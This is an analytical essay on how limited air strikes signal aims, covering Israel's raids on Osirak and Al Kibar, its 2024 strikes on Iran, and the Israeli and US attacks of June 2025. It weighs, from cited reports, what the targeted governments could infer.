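The Israeli letter of 1981 went well beyond Osirak, declaring that Israel would "under no circumstances" let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against its people. This became known as the Begin doctrine, after Prime Minister Menachem Begin. Amos Yadlin flew in the Osirak raid and headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007. In *The Begin Doctrine*, an article for the Israeli think tank INSS, he writes that the government had originally decided not to claim responsibility for the raid. He thinks Begin changed course because an election was about three weeks away.

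The doctrine limited what Israel would attack, but not how often. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, could infer that his palaces were safe but that any reactor he rebuilt in the open was not.

Israel kept its 2007 raid quiet. Its prime minister, Ehud Olmert, reportedly telephoned his Turkish counterpart straight afterwards and asked him to tell Assad that Israel would not tolerate another nuclear plant, but that it planned no further action and would not publicise the incident if Assad did not. Meir Dagan, the head of the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad, had been sure that Assad would not react to an attack that Israel kept secret, but Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, had feared all-out war.

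Assad described the target as an empty, unfinished military building. The day before, his vice-president had said it was an agricultural research centre, but the centre promptly denied this. Yadlin argues that Israel's silence gave Assad "room for denial" and spared him from having to retaliate or even condemn the raid.

American news organisations reported the raid within days, and in April 2008 the US government publicly described the site as a reactor, but Assad still did not retaliate. This seems to have been because, as with the Soviet pilots in Korea, no responsible government had forced the victim to answer in public while the incident was fresh. Israel's silence did not hide its aims from Assad, who had Olmert's private message and could see which building was gone.

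### Why neither country hit back

Iraq's failure to retaliate is weak evidence of what Saddam thought Israel wanted. Yadlin points out that Iraq had no border with Israel, had no missiles that could reach it, and was already fighting Iran. A government that believed Israel was bent on destroying it would have been just as unable to respond. Iraq did fire Scud missiles at Israel in 1991, but Yadlin thinks it would have done so anyway, to split the American-Arab coalition in the Gulf War.

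Other governments sympathized with Iraq. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* strongly condemned Israel's attack and found Iraq entitled to redress. The United States suspended aircraft deliveries to Israel, and Israel's Foreign Ministry (1981) responded with a public statement. These reactions gave Saddam a way to protest without fighting.

Syria is the better test because it could have gone to war. It bordered Israel, had missiles and chemical weapons, and had grown more confident after Israel's difficult war against Hezbollah in Lebanon the year before. Yadlin attributes Syria's restraint to Israel's silence. That is plausible, but Assad had other reasons to stay quiet. He had hidden the reactor from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and a loud protest would have invited questions about what Israel had bombed. He may also have expected to lose a war. Because Israel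 did not announce the raid, it is hard to tell whether Assad would have held back if it had.

Soon after the raid, Saddam met Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979. According to an account that Reiter quotes, Saddam asked why Israel could have nuclear weapons while Iraq could not, and said Iraq could not keep Israeli aggression at bay "without something to deter them with". If the account is accurate, Saddam did not see the raid as the end of the matter. He may never have thought that Israel meant to overthrow him, but he did think it meant to deny Iraq a weapon that Israel itself had. Like Pakistan's leaders in 2025, he may have found even that narrow aim intolerable.

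### Did the raid on Osirak delay an Iraqi bomb?

A raid can avoid starting a war and still fail to stop a country from developing the weapon. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources to reconstruct the history of Iraq's nuclear programme in *Revisiting Osirak*. She concluded that the attack on the Osirak reactor triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years after the attack, Iraq was nevertheless close to being able to build a bomb.

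In a 2010 article that Media Matters reproduced, she wrote that Iraq wanted a bomb before the June 1981 raid but had no organisation, staff or budget dedicated to nuclear weapons. By that September, it had a well-funded secret programme with its own organisation and staff. Saddam had also freed Jafar, who eventually ran the programme.

According to Reiter, the whole nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, or more than 17 times the staff and 25 times the money. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* mentions only a tenfold increase in both at the nuclear complex where Osirak stood. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the Iraqi scientists whose memoirs Reiter used disagreed with one another. The raid was also not the only cause of the growth. Saddam had ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979,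 after the revolution in Iran, and he sped up the work again after he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Reiter thinks Jeremy Tamsett has made the most careful case that the raid worked. Iraq had planned to make its bomb from plutonium, which forms in a reactor's uranium fuel. Tamsett argues that the loss of Osirak forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, which presented problems it could not overcome. On this view, Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 shows that the raid succeeded.

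The argument depends heavily on how much plutonium Osirak could have produced. The CIA estimated about one kilogram a year, the Iraqis two, the French four and the Israelis eight. Tamsett assumed 25. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about five kilograms, which would have taken Iraq five years to produce by the CIA's estimate and less than eight months by Israel's.

Iraq would also have had to make the plutonium unnoticed. Reiter reports that making enough for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. French technicians worked there continuously and filed daily reports. The diversion would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have stopped sending. Critics of the inspections replied that Iraq might have blocked the inspectors, or switched off the lights to blind the cameras on the pretext of a wartime blackout.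 American documents described in The Independent (2021) suggest that the European builders had already contained Iraq's ambitions.

Reiter's case about the reactor is strong, and Tamsett's figure of 25 kilograms is hard to defend. But the raid did deprive Iraq of French help, because France declined to rebuild the reactor. Braut-Hegghammer's mixed verdict fits the evidence best. Iraq lost a slow, foreign-monitored route to the bomb and put far more effort into a hidden one. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and secret plans for 1,000 more. Jafar expected to have enough material for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

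Israel's clarity about its aim may have contributed to this, because Saddam learned from the raid and the announcement exactly what Israel would bomb. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins. Jafar had advised Saddam to stay in the treaty and learn how to deceive the inspectors. The KGB, the Soviet security service, taught the Iraqis to disguise and scatter their factories. North Vietnam had similarly put missile batteries in the zones that American pilots had to avoid.

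### What happened after Al Kibar

The Syrian raid is a better example of a strike that achieved its aim, since Syria is not known to have built another reactor. The destroyed reactor was more dangerous than Osirak because it was not under inspection. It was likely intended to produce plutonium for weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. Islamic State later captured the area and might have seized the reactor if it had still been intact.

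But the raid did not remove all of Syria's nuclear material. In September 2026 the IAEA confirmed that Assad's government had been building a reactor, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Inspectors also found 73 tonnes of undeclared uranium, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026). Assad may have kept the uranium because he hoped to start again, or because he could not get rid of it without admitting he had it. Either way, the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very difficult.

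Yadlin counts both raids as successes because they delayed the programmes for longer than engineers would have predicted. Much of that extra delay came from the Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Syria's civil war. An attacker who delays a programme by a few years may benefit from such events but cannot plan on them.

### Studies of other attacks

The American political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began a broader comparison after the raid on Al Kibar. They collected every known strike on a nuclear programme since 1941, and the cases where governments seriously considered a strike but held back. Including the rejected plans let them test what leads a government to attack as well as what happens afterwards.

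*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, which covers the years to 2000, found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States were more likely to strike if they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) added that a history of violent conflict was usually necessary for an attack, and that most attacks took place during wars. It counted only two in peacetime, on Osirak and Al Kibar.

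Some strikes hindered a country's ability to build nuclear weapons. They worked best when the attacker knew where the facilities were, the facilities were in one place, and the programme depended on foreign suppliers who might withdraw. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft did limited damage to Iraq's programme because the planners did not know about many of the sites.

Reiter used a narrower method, examining Osirak as a single case and asking what the reactor could produce, whether inspectors would have noticed, and what Iraq did next. He considered the 1980 Iranian raid and the coalition's 1991 strikes much less successful than Osirak, and he doubted that even Osirak had succeeded. He concluded that diplomacy, inspections and sanctions had a better record.

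In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the result of a strike depends on how advanced the nuclear programme is. A country with very little nuclear technology may give up because rebuilding costs too much, while one that can already make its own bomb material has the skills to rebuild and a new reason to want a deterrent. She calls this a plausible hypothesis, but she has few cases to test it on. Besides the two Israeli raids, she counts only one other discriminate attack, the Allied sabotage of a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942-43.

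These studies measure whether attacks happened and whether they slowed a programme, not what the victims believed about the attacker's aims. The two peacetime cases, both Israeli strikes, are also too few to separate the effect of a narrow target from that of a cautious or exhausted victim.

### Conditions that seldom recur

Iraq's and Syria's programmes each depended on a single reactor. Both reactors were unfinished, so Israel could destroy them without spreading fallout. Yadlin observes that this leaves an attacker only a short time to act. An early strike is easy but hard to justify, and by the time other countries accept the danger, the reactor may be running.

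Few nuclear programmes since Osirak have depended on a single facility. Reiter notes that Iraq, North Korea and Iran all learned from Osirak to scatter and hide their facilities. Centrifuges are easier to scatter and hide than reactors, because a country can divide them among several buildings or put them underground. Fuhrmann and Kreps warned in 2012 that an attacker would have to destroy multiple facilities in Iran, as the United States tried to do in June 2025. An AI programme spread over many data centres would present a similar difficulty.

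Both victims were also in unusual circumstances. Iraq was fighting another war and could not reach Israel, while Syria had a secret to protect and could pretend that nothing important had happened. A stronger country that had publicly boasted of its programme would find it harder to hold back or to play down the attack. If its programme were also spread over several sites, the attacker would have to bomb more targets, and probably more air defences on the way, so the raid would look less like those on Osirak and Al Kibar.

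## What did Israel's spared targets tell Iran in 2024?

Iran in 2024 was far better able to hit back than Iraq had been in 1981 or Syria in 2007. Its missiles could reach Israel, and its nuclear programme had several sites, some deep underground. Israel attacked Iran twice that year, in April and October, and spared its declared nuclear facilities both times. Iran did not retaliate for either attack. Eight months after the second, Israel bombed the nuclear facilities in the Twelve-Day War.

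### One radar near Isfahan

On 1 April 2024 an Israeli air strike on an Iranian diplomatic building in Damascus killed seven officers of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force. Iran replied on the night of 13 April with more than 300 drones and missiles, its first attack on Israel from its own territory. Israel and its partners shot down almost all of them. According to The Iran Primer's *Limited Strike by Israel, Muted Response from Iran*, President Joe Biden told Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to "take the win" and said the United States would not support an attack on Iran.

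Israel attacked anyway on 19 April, but did very little damage. CSIS's *Assessing Israel's Strike on Iran* concludes from satellite images that the strike probably destroyed a single radar near Isfahan. The radar belonged to a Russian-made S-300 battery, a long-range system that was Iran's best air defence. It stood about 20 kilometres from the Isfahan Nuclear Technology Center and 100 kilometres from the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Israel had got a missile past the defences meant to protect Natanz, so Iran had to assume that Israel could hit Natanz too.

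The type of radar Iran lost may have helped keep the threat from causing panic. It guided interceptor missiles to their targets but did not search the sky for aircraft. CSIS argues that Iran could therefore remain fairly confident that no larger raid was coming, and had less reason to fire its own missiles before they were destroyed on the ground. This is plausible, but it assumes that Iranian commanders quickly worked out which radar they had lost.

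Israel did not claim the attack. Iran's foreign minister compared the drones to children's toys, although ABC News' *Satellite photos suggest Iran air defense radar struck in Isfahan* described burn marks around the radar's position. Israel's silence made it easier for Iran to deny that anything important had happened, as it had for Syria after Al Kibar. However, Israel's far-right national security minister broke that silence by publicly calling the strike "weak".

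Accounts differ on whether Israel wanted to do more. The Iran Primer says the war cabinet reportedly considered attacking nuclear sites and shelved its most severe plans after Biden's call. But The Jerusalem Post's June 2025 reconstruction of the debates says ministers never seriously considered bombing those sites in April, in which case Israel gave up little by sparing them.

### How the October list was made

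On 1 October Iran fired nearly 200 ballistic missiles at Israel. It was retaliating for the killings of a Revolutionary Guards general and Hassan Nasrallah, who led the Iran-backed Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. The missiles killed one person, a Palestinian in the West Bank, but one analyst counted at least 30 impacts at a single Israeli airbase.

Israel's first plans for a reply included energy and nuclear sites, according to two Israeli officials in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Israel struck air defenses around critical Iranian energy sites, officials say* (2024). Former prime minister Naftali Bennett publicly urged the government to destroy the nuclear programme at once. According to The Jerusalem Post, Netanyahu had by then become the leading hawk and was increasingly willing to defy Biden. Defence minister Yoav Gallant and armed forces chief Herzi Halevi also wanted to hit Iran hard,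 but were ready to leave the nuclear programme alone to keep American support.

Washington asked Israel to spare both the nuclear and the oil sites, and offered substitutes. The Times of Israel's *How Biden pushed Israel to limit its retaliatory strike on Iran* describes European penalties on Iran Air and new American sanctions on Iranian oil, meant to reduce the revenue that Israel had considered cutting by bombing. The United States also sent Israel a THAAD battery, which shoots down ballistic missiles, with about 100 soldiers to operate it. Before sending it, Washington wanted to know what Israel planned to attack, and a call between Biden and Netanyahu on 9 October satisfied Washington. American officials also said Israel could count on their help if Iran ever built a nuclear weapon. Jonathan Panikoff, a former American intelligence officer, took this to mean that Israel would have to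 show restraint now if it wanted help against nuclear sites later.

The Gulf states were lobbying Washington too. According to Ynet's *Gulf states urge US to stop Israel from bombing Iran's oil sites*, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar feared that Iran would retaliate against them, and they refused to let Israeli aircraft cross their airspace. The Saudis had reason to worry, because a 2019 attack on their Abqaiq refinery had briefly shut down more than 5% of the world's oil supply. Iran had also said repeatedly that its energy sites were a red line.

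By 15 October the press was reporting that Netanyahu had promised Biden to hit only military targets. Semafor's *Israel will strike Iran’s military sites, not nuclear or oil* (2024) noted that oil prices fell. Iranian officials could therefore read, 11 days before the attack, what kinds of targets Israel planned to hit and that Washington had pressed for that limit.

Netanyahu later said Israel had chosen its targets "according to its national interests and not according to American dictates." Panikoff thought that without American pressure Israel's decision would have been "far different". Both governments had reasons to slant their accounts. The Biden administration was ten days from an election and wanted credit for preventing a regional war. Netanyahu was facing complaints at home that the strike was a missed opportunity, according to Bronner (2024), *Israel’s limited attack on Iran may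 help foster a regional deal*.

The two accounts can be reconciled. The Jerusalem Post reports that Netanyahu was not sure Biden would help shoot down Iranian missiles if Israel attacked the nuclear sites. Israel could have accepted American limits because it needed American interceptors, and still truthfully said it was acting in its national interest.

American pressure probably mattered more for oil than for the nuclear programme. Israel's air force was not yet confident that it could operate among Iran's S-300s for long enough to cripple the nuclear programme. *Under U.S. Pressure, Israel Avoids Iran Nuclear Targets* (Davenport, 2024) adds that Israel would have had trouble destroying the deeply buried enrichment plant at Fordow without the largest American conventional bomb. The refineries were above ground and much easier to damage, so limited military capability is a poor explanation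 for why Israel spared them.

### The attack of 26 October

Israel warned Iran the day before its attack. According to Axios' *Israel sent message to Iran ahead of attack and warned against response* (2024), it used several third parties, including the Dutch foreign minister, to explain in general terms what it would and would not attack. It also threatened a larger attack if Iran retaliated, especially if Israeli civilians were hurt. Iran received the message in time to prepare its response, unlike Pakistan in May 2025.

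More than 100 aircraft took part in the raid, which lasted about four hours and hit some 20 military sites. The first wave attacked air defences, and two more attacked missile and drone bases and factories. According to Israeli and Iranian officials, Israel disabled three S-300 systems that night, having disabled one in April. Russia is believed to have delivered only four to Iran.

Israel destroyed large solid-fuel mixers at the missile factories. Iran International's *Israel’s strike on Iran ‘very significant’* (2024) cites an estimate that Iran would need months, or possibly more than a year, to replace them. Israel said Iran's output would fall from 14 new missiles a week to one. Iranian officials disputed the damage. Four Iranian soldiers and one civilian died.

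Israel spared Iran's oil and gas industry but hit the air defences beside it, at the Abadan refinery, a gas refinery in Ilam province, and the port and petrochemical complex at Bandar Imam Khomeini. An Israeli official said satellite images would show that, at the petrochemical complex, Israel had hit only the air defence battery. However, the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, October 28, 2024* (2024) mentions damage to a storage unit inside the Abadan refinery.

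Iran still had its refineries, but it had lost some of the means to defend them, and Israel had threatened a larger attack if Iran retaliated. This left the energy sites under a greater threat than if Israel had only spared them. Hamid Hosseini, an Iranian oil expert, called the message clear and said Iran should "not continue the tensions."

### The building at Parchin

Israel's attack on Parchin, a military complex about 30 kilometres southeast of Tehran, fits badly with the claim that it spared the nuclear programme. Three of the four buildings it attacked there were for mixing missile fuel. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2* (2024), the fourth, Taleghan 2, had held a chamber for testing high explosives in the early 2000s, during the Amad Plan, Iran's secret nuclear-weapons effort.

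American and Israeli officials later said that Iranian scientists had recently resumed weapons research at the site. In Naharnet's *Israel destroyed Iranian nuclear arms research facility in October attack*, a former Israeli official says the raid destroyed equipment for designing the plastic explosives that help set off a nuclear device. The White House had privately warned Iran in June about suspicious research. Iran denied seeking nuclear weapons.

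A Western government told the Institute for Science and International Security that there was evidence of recent weapons-related work in the building, but the Institute could not establish exactly what the work was. Such explosives also have other military uses. Within ten days of the raid, Iran had covered the ruins and screened them off, as would be expected if it were removing sensitive equipment. The head of the IAEA said the agency had no information that nuclear material had ever been there. That does not contradict the officials, since research on explosives does not require nuclear material.

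On 28 October the US State Department said the attack had included no nuclear-related targets. Three weeks later Netanyahu told parliament that it had damaged a "specific component" of the nuclear programme, as reported in CP24's *Netanyahu says Israel's October attack hit a component in Iran nuclear program* (2024). The American statement is accurate only if "nuclear" means the facilities Iran had declared.

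By bombing Taleghan 2, Israel could hit weapons research without openly breaking its assurance to Biden. Iran could not complain about the loss without admitting to work it denied, much as Assad could not complain about the loss of his reactor. An Israeli government source told the Institute that sending a message was one of several reasons for bombing the building.

Only some Iranians would have received that message. An American official told reporters that most of the Iranian government did not know about the research. Officials who had not heard of it probably saw Taleghan 2 as just another destroyed building at a missile plant. The few who knew about it would have learned that Israel had discovered their secret and was willing to attack nuclear-weapons work while publicly describing its targets as purely military. They therefore had less reason than their colleagues to believe that Natanz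 was safe.

### Why Iran did not answer at once

Iran's armed forces reported minor damage and said they had stopped most of the incoming missiles. State television interviewed children on their way to school. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said on 27 October that Iranians should neither exaggerate the attack nor play it down, and left the response to his officials. President Masoud Pezeshkian promised a proportionate reply but said Iran did not want war.

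Iran's tone then hardened. The Iran Primer's *Israel Strikes Iran* attributes this partly to satellite images in the Western media, which showed how much damage Israel had done. On 2 November Khamenei promised "a crushing response", but Iran did not attack Israel again before the war of June 2025.

The choice of targets made it easier for Iran to hold back. A government can describe a ruined fuel mixer on a closed military base as minor damage, but it would struggle to say the same about a burning refinery. Hamidreza Azizi, a researcher at a German institute, told RFE/RL's *Israel's Calibrated Attack On Iran Gives Both Countries An Off-Ramp* that the reported advance warning suggested Israel wanted to keep the conflict within certain boundaries.

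Iran had other reasons to wait, though. It had just lost its best air defences. Many had expected Hezbollah to answer an attack on Iran with thousands of long-range missiles, but it had managed to fire only a handful at Israel. In the White House's *Background Press Call on Israel's Targeted Strikes Against Military Targets in Iran* (2024), an official promised "consequences" if Iran responded. Pezeshkian also hinted that a ceasefire in the region could soften Iran's reply. As with Iraq in 1981, the delay is therefore weak evidence that Tehran considered Israel's aims limited.

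Iranian officials seem to have been frightened in private. Three of them spoke of deep alarm that the energy sites were now vulnerable to attack. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group said at the time that the raid looked like a "potential preamble" to a more effective strike, perhaps even on nuclear sites.

### What the June war says about October

Israel may have limited its strikes because it had no wider aims, because Washington would not accept a larger attack, or because it had to remove the air defences before it could launch one.

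Israel's behaviour in the week of the October raid is consistent with wanting only to punish the missile attack and deter another, but its behaviour over the next eight months fits that aim badly. That week, Israel announced that its response was over, and the Americans told Iran that the exchange should end there. Iran did not retaliate, yet Israel attacked again in June. Two days after the October raid, Netanyahu had told parliament that Israel was pursuing a long-term strategy against Iran's nuclear programme, according to JNS's *At Knesset, Netanyahu urges dismantling of Iran’s ‘evil axis’*. Ynet's *Netanyahu* reports that he said during the June war that he had ordered the programme's elimination in November 2024.

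Israel's aims in October were therefore wider than its target list, though not necessarily unlimited.

American pressure best explains why Israel spared the oil sites, and probably explains part of its decision to spare the nuclear ones. Iran knew about that pressure, so it could infer little about Israel's own aims from the spared sites. It could expect the restraint to last for as long as Israel needed American help. By June 2025 Israel needed that help less, because Hezbollah had accepted a ceasefire, Assad had fallen, Israeli aircraft controlled the skies over Syria, and Netanyahu had more confidence in Israel's missile defences. The Jerusalem Post reports that President Donald Trump asked Netanyahu to hold off and that he attacked anyway, although Trump later said he had favoured the operation. An American request for restraint had worked in October 2024 but failed in June 2025, which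 suggests that Israel had held back in October more because it depended on American help than because Washington asked.

The October raid prepared the way for the June war, whether or not Israel intended it to. After the raid, Israeli leaders believed they could destroy the nuclear facilities almost at will. Some details suggest they were already thinking ahead. PISM's *Israel Strikes Iran in Retaliation* (2024), a Polish think tank's analysis, says the aircraft fired from a safe distance over Iraq, so they had less need to destroy air defences to protect themselves that night. The batteries beside the refineries also guarded sites that Israel did not attack.

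But Israel did not launch the larger attack at once, as it might have if it had already decided on it. Its leaders debated a strike on Iran's nuclear sites again after 26 October, and Netanyahu decided to wait. Hezbollah was still firing hundreds of rockets a day, Hamas held about 100 hostages, and he expected Trump to agree to an attack in mid-2025. At the end of November, Israeli intelligence and the air force met for ten hours to work out how to strike Iran's main military assets. The date Netanyahu gave for his order also falls after the October raid. He is unlikely to have given a date later than the real one, because during a war he had reason to make the campaign look long prepared.

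The evidence best fits the view that Israel's government accepted American limits in October, used the targets still open to it to make a bigger attack easier, and decided on that attack within weeks. If so, Iranian analysts could not have inferred the decision from the October targets, because Netanyahu had not yet made it. Iran could see that it had lost its S-300s and that Russia, which needed such systems for its war in Ukraine, was unlikely to replace them soon. Israeli officials came to believe that Iran was moving more of its nuclear work underground, including to a deeper site at Natanz. This was a sensible precaution, but it also gave Israel a reason to attack before Iran finished digging.

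## How narrow were the June 2025 strikes on Iran?

In June 2025 Israel bombed the Iranian nuclear sites it had spared the previous October, along with military commanders, fuel depots and eventually a prison. The United States joined the war for one night and bombed three nuclear sites. Iran had to judge whether two allied attackers with very different target lists had the same aims.

### Israel's growing list

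Before dawn on 13 June, more than 200 Israeli aircraft attacked about 100 targets, including the enrichment plant at Natanz, missile bases and air defences. Israel also killed about 30 generals within minutes, as well as several nuclear scientists. Netanyahu said the operation was aimed at Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, which he called a threat to Israel's survival.

Israel's targets soon extended well beyond those programmes. On 14 June it hit gas facilities in Bushehr province, fuel depots in Tehran and the defence ministry. On 16 June it bombed the state broadcaster during a live programme. It also reportedly attacked a meeting of the Supreme National Security Council, where President Pezeshkian hurt his leg. On 23 June, the day before the ceasefire, about 50 aircraft struck central Tehran. They hit the headquarters of the Basij, a militia that helps suppress protests, and Evin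 Prison, which holds many political prisoners. Iran later said 80 people had died at the prison.

A broadcaster and a prison have nothing to do with enriching uranium or building missiles. The attack on Evin prison could still have been a reprisal, and Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, called it a response to Iranian missiles that had hit Israeli civilians. But he also posted "long live freedom", which sounded like he was encouraging Iranians to rise up.

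Other Israeli statements also suggested wider aims. Netanyahu said on 15 June that regime change could certainly result from the war, and defence minister Israel Katz said on 19 June that Khamenei could not be allowed to continue to exist. After the war, Katz said that Israel had wanted to kill Khamenei but had not found an opportunity. If so, Israel did not deliberately spare him, and Iran could not take his survival as a sign that Israel's aims were limited.

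Eisenstadt (2026) points out in *Deterrence and Escalation Dynamics with Iran* that neither Israel nor Iran made sustained attacks on the other's critical infrastructure. He regards their strikes on each other's petrochemical plants as calibrated signals. Iran also did not attack Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona. Israel attacked Iran's internal security forces mainly in Tehran, not systematically across the country as a state set on overthrowing the government might have done. I think Israel's leaders would have welcomed the government's fall and took some steps to encourage it, but did not make the campaign depend on it.

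### One night, three sites

The American raid began at about 2.10 a.m. Iranian time on 22 June. Seven B-2 stealth bombers dropped 14 30,000-pound (13.6-tonne) GBU-57 bombs on Fordow and Natanz. No air force had used the bomb in combat, and Israel had none. A submarine also fired more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan. The strikes on all three sites took 25 minutes.

| | Israel, 13–24 June | United States, 22 June |
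|---|---|---|
| Scale | More than 1,270 air strikes on over 900 targets, by Israel's count | About 75 guided weapons |
| Nuclear programme | Natanz, Isfahan, the Arak reactor, centrifuge workshops, scientists, roads into Fordow | Fordow, Natanz, Isfahan |
| Armed forces | Air defences, missiles, airbases, more than 30 senior officers | Only fire to suppress air defences along the route |
| Energy | Gas facilities and fuel depots | None |
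| Government | Ministries, state television, police headquarters, Evin Prison | None |

American officials made sure Iran knew how short their target list was. At a Pentagon briefing that morning, transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025), Hegseth said the operation had not targeted Iranian troops or the Iranian people. He said it "was not and has not been about regime change" and that its scope was "intentionally limited". He added that Washington was sending Iran private messages through several channels. PBS described the remark about troops as a veiled request that Iran not retaliate against Americans.

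Hegseth coupled the reassurance with a threat, repeating Trump's warning that the United States would meet any retaliation with far greater force. He contrasted the limited raid with the nearly unlimited capabilities of the American military. If Iran retaliated, it risked losing anything the bombers had left alone.

### Trump's remarks on regime change

Trump soon undercut his own officials. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Vice President J.D. Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had also denied that the aim was regime change. Hours after Vance spoke, Trump (2025) asked in *Truth Social Posts of June 22, 2025* "why wouldn't there be a Regime change???" if Iran's rulers could not make the country great again. On 17 June, he had written that the United States knew where Khamenei was hiding but would not kill him, at least for now.

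Two days after the raid, Trump said he did not want regime change because it "takes chaos" (Sherman, 2026, *Trump criticized regime change as 'reckless' policy for years*). Iranian officials had reason to give his remarks more weight than Hegseth's, since Trump would decide whether to order another raid. But he had taken both positions on regime change within three days, so the three bombed sites were probably a better guide to what he wanted that week than anything he had written.

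Tehran may not have been the only audience. In a paper for a Belgian defence institute, De Neve interprets the raid partly as a signal to rival major powers. If so, Washington had a reason to display its most impressive bomb regardless of what it wanted from Iran.

### Had the raid finished the job?

A narrow strike is more reassuring if the attacker thinks it has achieved its aim. If the target survives, the victim should expect another raid, even if the attacker only wants to destroy that target.

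Trump immediately said the sites were obliterated. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported extremely severe damage but said it was too early to know what remained. The first American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by only a few months. On 25 June the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Iran would have to rebuild all three facilities entirely. Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025) noted that Caine sounded more reserved than Hegseth at a briefing the next day. By early July the Pentagon estimated the delay at one to two years.

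Iran changed its account too. It first said Fordow had not suffered serious damage, but its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later acknowledged severe damage to the nuclear sites. The head of the IAEA judged that the main enrichment plants no longer worked. But Eisenstadt reports that Iran's highly enriched uranium was apparently still buried at the three sites, and that Iran might have spare centrifuges. As of early 2026, he saw no sign that Iran was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

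Trump's exaggeration may have helped to end the war, because a president who has announced complete success has little reason to strike again. But by 27 June he was saying he would "without question" bomb Iran again if it enriched uranium to a dangerous level.

### Fourteen missiles for fourteen bombs

Iran answered the United States on 23 June by firing 14 ballistic missiles, with advance notice, at Al Udeid air base in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), American and partner forces shot down 13 and let the last one go because it threatened nothing. Eisenstadt says one missile got through and reportedly damaged a communications facility. Nobody was hurt. Trump called the response very weak and thanked Iran for the warning.

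In a statement quoted by NDTV, Iran's Supreme National Security Council said that Iran had fired as many missiles at the US base in Qatar as the United States had used bombs, and that the base was far from Qatari towns. The Associated Press' *Iran says missile attack matched number of US bombs* took this as a sign that Iran probably wanted to de-escalate.

Iran's missile attack was a matched reprisal of the kind Schelling had praised after the Tonkin Gulf raid, though Iran was responding to a provocation that had really happened. Caine had announced the number of American bombs the day before, so both governments knew the figure. The match was loose, since Iran left the Tomahawks out of its count and 14 missiles could not do to an airbase what 14 of the largest American bombs had done to Fordow and Natanz. Matching the damage would have required killing Americans or wrecking something valuable,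 and Trump had promised to retaliate for that. Washington had seen Iran do something similar in January 2020, when Iran gave warning before firing missiles at American troops at Ain al-Asad in Iraq.

In a separate, harsher statement quoted by Rudaw, Iran's armed forces called Al Udeid Washington's "largest strategic asset" in the region and promised to answer any attack on Iran's sovereignty. Iran could present the attack at home as a major blow even though Americans could see that it had done almost no harm.

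### Why the war ended so quickly

Within hours of the attack on Al Udeid, Trump announced that Israel and Iran had agreed to a ceasefire, which Qatar had helped to arrange. Araghchi denied that there was an agreement but said Iran would stop if Israel did. The ceasefire took effect on the morning of 24 June and almost collapsed. Israel accused Iran of firing two more missiles and sent aircraft to retaliate. Trump pressed Netanyahu to call off the jets while they were on their way, and Israel destroyed a single radar near Tehran.

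The short American target list and Iran's warning best explain why the United States and Iran fought only one round. If the United States had bombed Iranian commanders, or if Iran had killed American troops, each would have had more reason to continue. But neither the list nor the warning explains why the war between Israel and Iran ended, because those two countries had been exchanging much heavier fire for ten days.

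Exhaustion explains more of that. Iran had been looking for a way out for a week. On 15 June Pezeshkian sent Israel a message through the president of Cyprus, and Israeli media reported that Iran was asking Qatar and Oman to help stop the attacks. By Eisenstadt's figures, Iran had lost about 80% of its air defences and more than half of its mobile missile launchers by the end of the fighting. Israel was also under strain. RUSI, a British defence think tank, described the Israeli public as exhausted by almost two years of war, and there were reports, which the army denied, that Israel was running short of interceptors.

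American pressure on Israel probably determined the exact day the war ended. Without it, Israel might well have answered the missiles of 24 June with a large raid, and Iran would have had to reply. The bombing of Fordow made the pressure easier for Israel to accept, because it did what Israel could not do alone and let Netanyahu claim victory. So the American raid may have shortened the war more by giving Israel a reason to stop than by reassuring Iran.

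Eisenstadt suggests that Iran's reply was also mild because the Islamic Republic has tried to avoid major conventional wars since its eight-year war with Iraq. He argues that many American predictions of an all-out war in 2025 overlooked this. If he is right, Iran might have answered a somewhat wider American attack with similar caution. But he adds that leaders who believe their survival is in immediate danger might retaliate without restraint.

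### Can a victim read two allies separately?

Iran clearly responded differently to the United States and Israel. It fired 14 missiles at an American base, after giving notice, and more than 550 at Israel over the whole war. But a government can respond differently to two enemies because one is much stronger, without believing that their aims differ.

There was plenty of evidence that the allies were working together. Hegseth described the defence of Israel as part of the operation's purpose. Caine said the bombers had taken advantage of Israel's preparatory work on their approach, but that the two air forces stayed out of each other's airspace. American forces were also helping shoot down the missiles Iran fired at Israel.

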